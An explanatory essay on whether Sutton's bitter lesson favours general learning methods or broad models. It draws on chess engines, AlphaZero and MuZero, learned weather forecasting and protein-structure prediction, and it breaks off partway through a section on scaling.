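# Does the bitter lesson favour general methods or general models?

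## What Sutton's bitter lesson says

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the long run, artificial intelligence (AI) methods that make use of growing computation outlast methods that rely on what people already know about a problem. It comes from Rich Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial, error and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation" work best in the end, by a large margin. The lesson is bitter because most researchers had hoped that methods built on human knowledge would win.

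### Models, training and search

A *model*, in machine learning, is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. *Training* sets those numbers by repeating the same steps, often many millions of times. The model produces an output, and a procedure measures the error against the training data and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. Most models today are neural networks, whose parameters are the strengths of the connections between layers of simple units. A *language model* is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

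AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, shows how these parts work together. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that receives a board position and returns a probability for each move, along with an estimate of how the game will end. The parameters start out random, so the program plays randomly at first. It plays against itself, each finished game counts as a loss, a draw or a win under the rules, and training adjusts the parameters to bring the estimates closer to the real results. Nobody tells the program that a queen is worth more than a pawn. This is *learning* in Sutton's sense, in which data or experience, rather than rules written by a person, determines the system's behaviour.

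*Search* means finding a good action or answer by examining many candidates. A chess program can follow its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own replies to those, score the positions it reaches, and work backward to the move that leaves it best off. AlphaZero combines search with learning. Its network proposes promising moves, the search examines where they lead, and training brings the network's proposals closer to what the search found. Both search and learning can use more computation, since a faster machine can examine more positions and play more practice games. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's practice games.

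The remaining term, *domain knowledge*, means what people know about a subject and build into a system by hand. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat in 2017, contained a lot of it. Its developers had defined features such as pawn structure, king safety and holding both bishops, and given each a weight. The program added up the weighted features to score a position.

### The claim and its cause

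Sutton attributes the bitter lesson mainly to the falling price of computation. He treats Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as one case of a wider pattern in which the cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially. If that cost halved every two years, a fixed budget would buy about a thousand times as much computation after twenty years. Yet Sutton writes that most researchers have worked as though the computation available to them would stay constant. On that assumption, adding human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a system, but the assumption fails over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

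Sutton bases the lesson on four historical observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and it is satisfying. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning.

A method can look worse for two decades and still be the better bet. Suppose a hand-built system scores 60 on a test, gains 2 points a year as its makers refine it, and stops at 80. A method that scales with computation starts at 20 and gains 3 points a year as computation grows.

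| Year | Hand-built system | Scaling method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 66 | 29 |
| 10 | 80 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 25 | 80 | 95 |

A three-year project comparing the two would end with the hand-built system 37 points ahead, and anyone who had to deliver a product in year five would be right to choose it. The scaling method catches up only in year 20. That date depends on the numbers. Without the ceiling at 80, the hand-built system would keep its lead until year 40. If the scaling method gained 6 points a year, it would catch up in year 10, and if computation stopped growing, it would stop improving and never catch up. The example also assumes that the scaling method has no ceiling. Sutton's essay makes roughly that assumption about search and learning, which "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation.

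Sutton concedes that building in human knowledge and scaling computation need not conflict, but holds that they usually do. Writing down knowledge takes time away from work on scaling, and people become committed to the approach in which they have invested. Hand-built knowledge also complicates a method in ways that make it harder for the method to use more computation.

Early chess programs illustrate the technical point. According to McCarthy's (1997) review *AI as Sport*, these programs discarded unpromising moves without examining them, as human players do. Around 1969, programmers made them examine every move instead. The programs improved because the old rules had sometimes discarded good moves, which a faster computer could not have found while those rules were in place.

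Sutton's last reason is more philosophical. He thinks the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space, objects or symmetry, are endlessly complex because the world they reflect is, so simple hand-written versions will always fall short. He concludes that people should build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself. This argument is much more speculative than the historical observations, and one could accept the observations while doubting the argument.

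### The four cases

Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, through massive, deep search on special hardware, though it also contained a good deal of hand-written chess knowledge. According to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), Deep Blue considered 200 million positions a second and Kasparov two. Sutton says that most computer-chess researchers, who had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game, were dismayed and said that brute force was neither a general strategy nor the way people played.

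Documents from the time support this. McCarthy complained that chess programmers had been "substituting computer power for thought" and wanted tournaments to severely limit computation. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that only a year earlier he had told students that computers were many years from challenging the best humans. He also observed that many people were rushing to declare Deep Blue's victory irrelevant to the future of AI.

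The same pattern appeared about twenty years later in the board game Go. The methods that had worked in chess did poorly in Go because a player has roughly 200 possible moves at each turn, against 37 in chess, and nobody had managed to write a good rule for scoring a position. McCarthy thought in 1997 that Go programs would have to divide the board into regions and analyse them somewhat separately, as people do. Progress came instead from Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers introduced in 2006. It judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it and concentrates on the moves that win most often. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly et al., 2012) reports that the strongest classical programs had reached the amateur rank of 6 kyu on a popular Go server, while the best program using the new search reached 4 dan, a gain of nine ranks, or about nine handicap stones.

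The remaining progress came from learning. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed human play after learning only from games against itself.

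Human knowledge was somewhat more useful in Go than Sutton suggests when he writes that efforts to use it "proved irrelevant, or worse". For some years the strongest programs combined it with search. Gelly and colleagues acknowledge that MoGo, one of the leading tree-search programs, got its best results by adding patterns from expert games and handcrafted knowledge. This fits Sutton's own observation that such knowledge helps in the short term, and AlphaGo Zero later did without it.

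Sutton's speech recognition example is a competition that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and use statistics to infer the likeliest chain behind a recording. The statistical systems did much more computation and won. Over the following decades, statistics came to dominate all of language processing. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, continued the trend, using less human knowledge, more computation and very large training sets.

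In Sutton's account of computer vision, early researchers designed programs to look for edges, simple solid shapes, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of distinctive points in an image. Modern neural networks use none of these and perform much better. They keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter at every place in the image, and certain kinds of invariance, meaning that some changes to the image don't change the answer. Both are still human knowledge about images, so even in Sutton's account, built-in knowledge shrinks a great deal but doesn't disappear.

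Sutton bases a lesson about a whole science on only four cases, which he chose knowing how each had turned out. The essay does not count any fields in which hand-built knowledge remained competitive. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not apply to the next seventy years.

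### Weak and strong methods

The dispute behind the essay is much older than the essay. In the same interview Sutton recalled that AI researchers used to call search and learning "weak" methods, because they relied on general principles alone, and to call methods "strong" when they drew power from human knowledge. (The phrase "weak AI", a common name for systems limited to one task, is unrelated. The weak methods were the general ones.)

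Newell, another of the field's founders, dates the dispute between search and knowledge to 1965–1980 in his survey *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983). By 1965 it had become clear that the main AI programs all worked by searching through possible steps, guided by rules of thumb. Some researchers concluded that intelligence came from large amounts of highly specific expertise rather than from search.

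The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who led one of the groups that took this view, wrote in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that programs "must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". His opening example was PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease. Its knowledge of diagnosis consisted of 55 if-then rules, which engineers had drawn out of a single expert with the help of 100 patient cases. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with the expert between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly one counted agreement. The work took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. Strong methods appealed because no general method of the 1970s could have produced anything like this with so little work.

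Some researchers thought the field could use both weak methods and task knowledge. In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell proposed that weak methods might be the basic methods of all intelligent systems, with any available knowledge about a task shaping the search. In his survey, Newell likewise notes that search kept appearing inside the knowledge-rich programs, except where the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge put in, and he regards the dispute as moot by 1980. Sutton, by contrast, said in 2025 that the weak methods had "totally won".

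AlphaZero has a great deal of chess knowledge. It examined about 80,000 positions a second where Stockfish examined 70 million, and it beat Stockfish without losing a game in a match of 100. It could win with so few because its network had learned which moves were worth examining. Feigenbaum was right, at least here, that a great deal of specialist knowledge can replace a great deal of search. If Sutton is right, the mistake was to assume that people would have to keep supplying that knowledge.

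Feigenbaum's group also believed that expertise is specialised and that little of it carries over from one field to another. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. Nothing in the four cases, including the success of learning, contradicts this. DeepMind used the same training procedure to teach AlphaZero chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate copy for each game.

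As Patel remarked to Sutton, people have nevertheless used the essay to justify building ever larger language models, each meant to handle almost any task people can describe in words. Whether the essay supports that use depends on whether it predicts that one broad model will replace specialised systems, or only that the systems doing the work, however narrow, will be learned.

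## The difference between a general method and a broad model

AI researchers use the word "general" for both methods and models. A method is a procedure for making systems, and it is *general* if, with little change, it produces good systems for many different problems. A model is a system that a method produces. It is *broad* if it performs many different tasks with one set of parameters, and *narrow* if it performs one task or a small family of them.

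A training method M takes a problem P, such as a collection of labelled photographs or a game to practise, and returns parameters θ = M(P). We can measure the generality of M by running it afresh on many problems, which may give different parameters each time, and counting the problems on which the resulting model does well. We can measure the breadth of a single model by keeping θ fixed and counting the tasks it performs well.

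Suppose a method succeeds on 100 problems, but each run produces a model that can solve only one of them. The method's generality is 100, and each model's breadth is 1. A single model trained on all 100 problems would have a breadth of 100 if it solved them all well. The earlier successes don't guarantee this, since the problems would share parameters and learning one might make the model worse at another.

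Both counts depend on what "well" means and on what counts as one task. The generality of a method also depends on how much people may adjust the procedure between problems. These questions have no standard answers, and the answers chosen affect some of the cases below.

### Four kinds of system

A method's generality and a model's breadth vary independently. There are examples of all four combinations of general or specialised method and broad or narrow model, although one of the examples is broad only in its aim.

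| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | PUFF, the lung-disease program | Cyc (in aim) |
| Learned | AlphaZero's chess network | A large language model |

PUFF could only diagnose lung disease. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge by hand, in formal logic, so that programs could reason about almost anything, but it never came close to that goal.

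Still, researchers who wanted breadth have often tried to get it by writing knowledge down, as Cyc's builders did. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls that AI researchers once widely expected to solve intelligence by encoding human skills as rules and human knowledge as databases. Even McCarthy, a rare advocate of generality at the time, thought it would come from better knowledge bases.

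The bitter lesson is a prediction that learned systems will outlast hand-built ones (the rows of the table). One can accept it without any view about whether models should be narrow or broad (the columns).

Hand-building can itself be a fairly general method. Interviewing an expert and writing down rules works, in principle, in any field that has experts. But each new field takes more hours of people's time, and a faster computer does little to reduce them. Sutton wrote of general methods "that leverage computation", and that condition excludes the interviews.

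### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero is the clearest case of a general method that produces narrow models. Silver and colleagues trained a separate model for each of chess, shogi and Go, using the same network design, self-play training, tree search and number of training steps (700,000). Nearly all the numerical settings were also the same. The main exception was the random noise that made the program try unusual moves, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

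The researchers also had to encode each game for the network. They represented a position as a stack of grids, with one number for each square or point. One grid might mark the player's own knights, for example, and another the opponent's. They encoded the possible moves separately for each game.

| Game | Input grids | Possible moves | Practice games | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 119 | 4,672 | 44 million | 9 hours |
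| Shogi | 362 | 11,259 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | 17 | 362 | 21 million | 34 hours |

Each game had its own network, and Plaat points out that one trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well. The chess network could not play Go at all without alteration, because it takes an eight-by-eight board as input and none of its 4,672 outputs represents placing a stone.

AlphaZero became more general partly by giving up a trick that worked only in Go. The rules of Go stay the same if the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, turned every training position into eight. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction, and AlphaZero did not use the trick in any of its three games, including Go. It still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40.

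AlphaZero was the first program to be both general and strong. According to Plaat, developers had usually written a separate program for each game, and programs meant to play many games had generally played less well.

AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game. Its search used them to work out the position after each move, rule out illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned to plan without them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into an array of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and calculates the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third estimates, from any hidden state, which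 actions look promising and how well the game will turn out.

MuZero's tree search runs entirely on these hidden states. To choose a move, the program follows many imagined sequences of actions and picks an action that the search favoured. Training then looks five steps ahead from positions in past games. It compares the network's predictions with the actions the search favoured, the rewards that followed and how the game went, and adjusts all three parts together. Nothing forces a hidden state to resemble the real board. It only has to support good predictions. (MuZero does still receive the list of legal moves for the position it is actually in.)

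Schrittwieser and colleagues applied this method, MuZero, to chess, shogi, Go and 57 video games for the Atari 2600 console. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also beat the previous best method in 42 of the 57 Atari games. However, in the standard test it scored zero at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where human testers scored about 4,750 points, and it did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

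As with AlphaZero, some details varied between games. The search ran 800 simulations for each move in the board games but only 50 in Atari, where there are far fewer actions to consider. More importantly, each game had its own network. The researchers report using 1,016 chips for each board game and 40 for each Atari game, which implies a separate training run for each of the 60 games. DeepMind applied the method to one game with AlphaGo Zero, three with AlphaZero and 60 with MuZero, but each trained network could still play only one game.

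### Ord's remark and Sutton's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord drew attention to this feature of MuZero, and Patel raised his point with Sutton in their 2025 interview. Patel described MuZero as "a general framework for training specialized intelligences" rather than a general intelligence, and added that one could not use it to train a single player of both chess and Go. Ord had wondered whether this limit was specific to MuZero or came from reinforcement learning itself. A reward carries little information (a whole game of chess ends in a win, a draw or a loss), so perhaps a system that learns from rewards can learn only one thing at a time.

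Sutton answered that "the idea is totally general". MuZero's developers had set it up one game at a time, and having one agent play all the games "was not their ambition". He compared an AI agent to a person, who lives in just one world. That world may contain both chess and Atari games, but Sutton regards them as different states the person encounters, not different tasks, so he would rather discuss transfer between states than between tasks.

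Ord and Sutton agree about what DeepMind built but disagree about whether it reveals a limit, and the published experiments cannot settle that. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not report trying to train one network on all 60 games and failing, so Patel's "couldn't" is stronger than their evidence. Plaat mentions that other researchers have trained single networks on several Atari games, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't rule out training one on all 60. But Sutton's reply doesn't show that one network of practical size would play 60 games as well as 60 networks do. The claim that an idea applies to any world is about the generality of a method, which is separate from the question of breadth, or how much one agent would learn in a world that contains everything.

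Calling tasks "states" doesn't remove the question of breadth. Breadth then means the range of states in which an agent acts well. MuZero's chess network is useless at Go whether we call Go a different task or a state that the network has never encountered.

### Earlier versions of the distinction

Ord's remark resembles two arguments from 2019, the year of Sutton's essay. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. The confusion is natural because in people, the same brain learns a skill and then performs it. In software, one system can develop a capability by building a second system that has it, without changing itself.

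Drexler therefore treated general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and attributed that ability to the AI development process as a whole. A laboratory whose automated tools could produce translation software one week, a theorem prover the next and aircraft-design software the week after would be generally intelligent in his sense, even if each product were narrow.

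Drexler also expected that services as different as these would, or at least readily could, run on substantially distinct systems. That does not follow from the distinction between learning and competence, because a process that can develop any capability might develop many of them in a single network, as the training of language models does. The success of these models counts against the stronger forecast, that such services would run on distinct systems, but not against the distinction between learning and competence.

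Chollet similarly distinguished a skill from the process that acquires it. When a person plays chess well, we can safely infer a more general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill might come from its programmers' knowledge and so reflect their intelligence.

The skill might also come from a huge amount of data. Chollet imagines a program that stores good actions for a vast number of situations and, in a new situation, uses the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries it could master any video game, but more entries would never make it better at anything else. His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game *Dota 2* from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top players but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players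 below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet's response was to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. This differs from both the generality of a method and the breadth of a model. AlphaZero's method worked for three games, but it needed 44 million games to learn chess, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. A method can therefore be both very general and very inefficient. Sutton tolerates inefficiency much more than Chollet does, because he assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper.

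Chollet also asked whether a system or its developers do the generalising. Coping with a situation that the developers foresaw is less impressive than coping with one that nobody foresaw, even if both are new to the system. The same question applies to methods. DeepMind's researchers wrote the input grids for chess, so part of AlphaZero's apparent generality was theirs. MuZero needed less of this help in Atari, where every game used the same format of screen images and the same set of 18 actions.

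These ideas are hard to turn into a test. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, to depend as little as possible on prior training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this ties the definition too closely to one class of puzzle, so that a high score might show only an aptitude for such puzzles. A similar objection applies to any test of a method's generality, because we can observe a learning process only through the tasks it learns. MuZero's 60 successes and failures, for example, are all evidence about games.

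### Hard cases

TabPFN is a neural network that makes predictions from tables. Given the records of some patients whose diagnoses are known and others whose diagnoses are missing, it can fill in the missing diagnoses without changing its parameters. The same network can also predict house prices from a different table. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) explains that it can do this mainly because its developers trained it on a great many artificial prediction problems, not because they gave it an architecture specialised for one kind of data. Researchers have also used it for forecasting and for data about networks, with light preparation of the inputs.

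TabPFN's breadth depends on whether one counts subjects or kinds of task. It can make predictions about an enormous number of subjects, but it performs roughly one kind of task, which is to predict a missing column. It is broader than a model trained on a single hospital's records but narrower than a language model, which can also translate, write programs and answer questions. Counting kinds of task seems more useful when comparing TabPFN with language models, so it makes sense to treat it as a specialised system that can be used in many fields.

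TabPFN is also hard to classify as either a method or a model. It takes in examples and returns predictions, as a learning method does, but it is a trained model with fixed parameters. The definitions still hold if one applies them separately to its training and its use. An ordinary training method produced TabPFN, which then serves as a fairly general method for problems with tabular data. Language models do something similar when a user includes a few worked examples in a request.

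A mixture-of-experts model is also hard to classify as broad or narrow, because it might be a collection of narrow models. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned component, the router, that sends each piece of the input to only a few of them. Many large language models use this design because it lets them have more parameters without using them all at every step.

It seems reasonable to require that a broad model's tasks share a substantial part of its parameters. Without this requirement, the definition of breadth could include a single file containing MuZero's 60 networks and a switch to select the right one for each game. The file would contain one set of parameters, in a sense, and it would play 60 games. But no parameter would contribute to more than one game, and further training in chess would not change how the file plays Go.

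By that standard, a typical mixture-of-experts language model is one broad model. Every input passes through some shared layers, training adjusts the router and the experts together, and a single expert can contribute to many kinds of text. The experts specialise somewhat, but not necessarily in subjects a person would recognise, such as law or chemistry. Sharing is a matter of degree, so a network with a small common core and a large separate part for each task would fall between the file and the language model.

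The same care applies to products that combine several programs. Rezaee distinguishes language models that carry out a computation themselves from those that orchestrate it, for example by writing code or calling a specialised tool. If a chatbot passes a chess position to Stockfish and reports the reply, the product's superb chess comes from Stockfish rather than from the language model's own parameters.

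### What Sutton's essay asks for

The essay can be read in two ways. On the *methods reading*, it predicts only that search and learning will replace built-in knowledge, however narrow the resulting systems are. The *models reading* adds the prediction that one broad model will take over the work of narrow systems.

Sutton writes mostly about methods. His opening sentence is about "general methods", and the first conclusion he draws at the end is about "the great power of general purpose methods". He wants researchers to build in "meta-methods", or ways of finding things out. The word "model" appears only in the name of hidden Markov models, and Sutton never writes in the essay that one system will do the work of many.

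Sutton's examples also fit the methods reading. Deep Blue played only chess, and the speech recognisers only recognised speech. When the defeated chess researchers complained that brute force was not a general strategy, Sutton could not have replied that Deep Blue was good at other things. The value of search at scale carried over from chess to Go, though no program did.

The best evidence that the lesson favours general models comes near the end of the essay, where Sutton writes that we want "agents that can discover like we can". A person can discover things about chess, chemistry and other people with the same brain. If "like we can" refers to this range, then Sutton is asking for a broad agent.

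But the phrase may refer only to the manner of discovery, and the rest of the sentence supports this reading. Sutton contrasts agents that discover with agents "which contain what we have discovered", so he is concerned more with where an agent's knowledge comes from than with how many subjects it covers. A narrow system can also make its own discoveries. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered each of the 12 most popular human chess openings without ever seeing a human game.

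Even if Sutton did mean range, he was asking for an agent that can learn about many things, which is different from a model that already performs many tasks. An agent with a very general ability to learn might spend its whole existence in one factory and become an expert only on that factory. A model that starts out full of human discoveries would fit Sutton's sentence badly, however many tasks it could perform.

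In 2025 Sutton compared an agent to a person, which suggests that he would like agents to be broad. But the sentence in the essay begins with "We want", so it expresses a goal for the field. The history of chess, Go, speech and vision gives no reason to expect that broad agents will replace narrow ones, because every winning system was narrow.

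## Whether narrow systems are now learned instead of engineered

Chess programs, weather forecasting systems and protein-structure predictors have stayed narrow while the way they work has changed, so they let us test the methods reading by itself. If that reading is right, learning should have replaced the rules and equations that people once wrote for these tasks. It mostly has, but people still design much of each system, and in at least one field the benefit of that design seems to grow with scale.

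### Chess engines

Deep Blue contained far more chess knowledge than Sutton suggests. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, points out in his notes on Sutton's essay that Deep Blue scored positions using roughly 8,000 features. One feature concerned rooks, which are most useful on a file (a column of the board) that no pawn blocks. If the blocking pawn could leave the file by capturing an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value it would have on an unblocked file. Its developers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov in 1997.

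The developers also chose chess knowledge over speed. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that an earlier version was level with Kasparov after four games in 1996, but Kasparov then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough, and the first aim for the next chip was to hold as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible. More programming could have made the whole system two to four times faster, but the team spent that effort on chess knowledge instead. Deep Blue, which Nielsen calls a hybrid, is therefore good evidence for the power of search but weak evidence that search makes hand-written knowledge unnecessary.

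Stockfish provides a cleaner test, because its developers replaced one part of the program, the hand-written formula for scoring positions, and measured the result. In August 2020 they added an alternative to the formula, a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which programmers had first used in shogi. The network takes basic facts about the position and returns a score. A typical move changes only a few of those facts, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating it all, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

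Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast games between a version of the chess engine that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses a hand-written formula. The network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, with draws counting as half. With more time and eight processor threads, the network version gained 89 points over 40,000 games. It searched only about half as many positions a second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

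Stockfish kept the old hand-written formula as an option until August 2023, when the developers deleted it. Version 16.1 was the first release without it. By the time it was deleted, the formula was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the project's wiki, which *SF wiki exploration* quotes. With that gap, it would be expected to score about 19% against the network.

Human chess ideas have since returned as inputs to Stockfish's neural network. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, adds inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 removes some of these as redundant and adds inputs describing pairs of pawns. The two releases gained up to 46 and 44 points over their predecessors, but each included other improvements, so we can't credit the new inputs with the whole gain. People chose to include threats and pawn pairs, and the network learned how much weight to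 give them during training.

People also still write and refine Stockfish's search, but the training data draws little on human chess knowledge. It consists of hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that, like AlphaZero, learned by playing itself.

Nielsen mainly objects to the bitter lesson's claim that general methods win "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. The chess engine Stockfish did not adopt a learned evaluation until 23 years after Deep Blue's victory. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, and a rough calculation supports this. Each of the 5,000 chips that generated AlphaZero's chess games in nine hours could perform up to 92 trillion simple operations a second. Hsu puts Deep Blue's theoretical peak at the equivalent of 40 trillion, so a machine of that speed would have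 needed about twelve years to generate the same games. A team that wanted to beat Kasparov in 1997 was therefore right to code its chess knowledge by hand.

### Weather forecasts

Weather is a harder test for the methods reading because the domain knowledge is so good. A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves the equations of fluid motion and heat step by step on a three-dimensional grid. Scientists have spent decades refining approximate formulas for processes smaller than a grid cell, such as most clouds.

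GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2023, is a neural network that forecasts the weather without solving these equations. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. Feeding the predictions back in extends the forecast to ten days, which takes less than a minute on one chip. GraphCast was more accurate than the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead that Lam's team compared. GenCast, a DeepMind system from 2024, produces a range of possible forecasts and beat ECMWF's equivalent on 97% of 1,320 such combinations.

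ECMWF began running its own learned system, AIFS, as a regular service in February 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% over its physics-based model on some measures, but kept the older model running too. Keeping both makes sense, because the physics-based model still did better than GraphCast and other learned systems on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in a 2025 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues. Such records are by definition more extreme than anything in the training data.

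The learned systems also depend on physics in a less visible way. GraphCast learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between historical observations. GraphCast and AIFS also start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions produced by the conventional system. Aardvark Weather, which Anna Allen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, removes this second dependence by starting from the observations themselves, and it beat the main American physics-based forecast on many variables. But its developers still used ERA5 in training. Physics-based models therefore still supply much of the data that the networks learn from, even where the networks have replaced them in making the forecast.

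### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and biologists have long wanted to predict the shape from the chain. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this far better than earlier programs. It was a learned system, but its developers had built a lot of biology and geometry into the network.

AlphaFold 2 compared the protein with related proteins from other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together are probably in contact. It kept a separate record for every pair of amino acids. Triangle updates adjusted each pair's record in light of a third amino acid, because the distances between any three points have to form a possible triangle. The part of the network that produced the shape was *equivariant*, meaning that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way.

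AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published in 2024, dropped AlphaFold 2's equivariance and relied less on related proteins. It starts with atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into place, much as image generators turn noise into pictures. But it kept the pair records and the triangle updates.

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed those too. The model, from Apple, uses only the standard transformer blocks used in language models. Like AlphaFold 3, it moves atoms from random positions into place. It has no built-in equivariance, so the researchers rotated the training examples at random so that the network would learn that orientation doesn't matter.

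They tested it on the 183 proteins in CAMEO22 and on 70 harder ones from CASP14, a blind prediction contest. The scores below are average TM-scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the predicted overall shape matches the real one.

| System | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| AlphaFlow | 0.840 | 0.740 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |
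| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |

The largest SimpleFold almost matched AlphaFold 2 on the easier set but fell well short on the harder one. Some of the gap may come from training rather than architecture. AlphaFlow is a version of AlphaFold 2 that researchers retrained to generate a range of plausible shapes, as SimpleFold does. It keeps all of AlphaFold 2's specialised components, yet it beats SimpleFold by only 0.02 on CASP14. As Wang and colleagues note, these tests usually accept only one correct shape, which favours a model that gives a single best guess.

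Larger SimpleFold models performed better, especially on the harder proteins, as one would expect from the bitter lesson. However, the largest model also trained on about four times as many structures as the others, so its improvement over the next-largest may not come from size alone.

SimpleFold still uses some built-in knowledge of chemistry. Its network groups atoms by amino acid and receives a standard shape for each amino acid from a rule-based program. Its training adds a penalty for errors in the distances between nearby atoms. It also relies on a separate language model trained on protein sequences.

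SimpleFold depends on earlier systems most importantly for its training data. It learned from about nine million structures, of which only about 160,000 came from laboratory experiments. Nearly all the rest were predictions from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which both use triangle updates. Wang and colleagues showed that a network can predict protein structures well without this machinery, but not that anyone could have trained such a network if the machinery had never existed.

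### Scarce data

The machine-learning researcher Max Welling anticipated this problem in a 2019 reply to Sutton. He argued that a system needs few human assumptions when it has enough data, but that human knowledge has to fill the gaps when data are scarce. Go is a favourable case because a computer can use the rules to generate as many games as needed, but it cannot generate experimental protein structures that way.

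Chemistry has the same difficulty, because learned descriptions of molecules typically need large amounts of data and the properties chemists want to predict are often expensive to measure. *How to do impactful research in artificial intelligence for chemistry* (Cheng, Ser and colleagues, 2024) reports that expert-designed descriptions of molecules predict well when data are scarce and generalise well beyond the training set. A chemist with 200 measurements is in roughly the same position as the Deep Blue team in 1997, except that cheaper computation alone won't produce the missing measurements.

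Computation can help indirectly if people know enough to simulate the subject or to build a good first predictor. ERA5 and the predicted protein structures are examples. They suggest a weaker version of Welling's objection, in which human knowledge is needed to produce the data but perhaps not to design the final network.

Researchers have tended to add some domain-specific structure back even to the network itself. In Rezaee's review, researchers who had trained language models on protein sequences alone later added information about three-dimensional shape. SaProt, for example, has extra symbols in its vocabulary for the local shape of the protein chain. Chemists who had represented molecules as text added back tools that work on the graph of atoms and bonds, because the text models did not reliably track rings and branches. Rezaee concludes that specialisation is "relocated rather than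 eliminated".

### Whether scale makes human design unnecessary

A defender of the bitter lesson could reply that larger models will not need these additions. Language models provide some evidence for this. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two models, one with 104 billion parameters and one with a trillion, to solve mathematics problems. Both started as models that had only learned to predict text.

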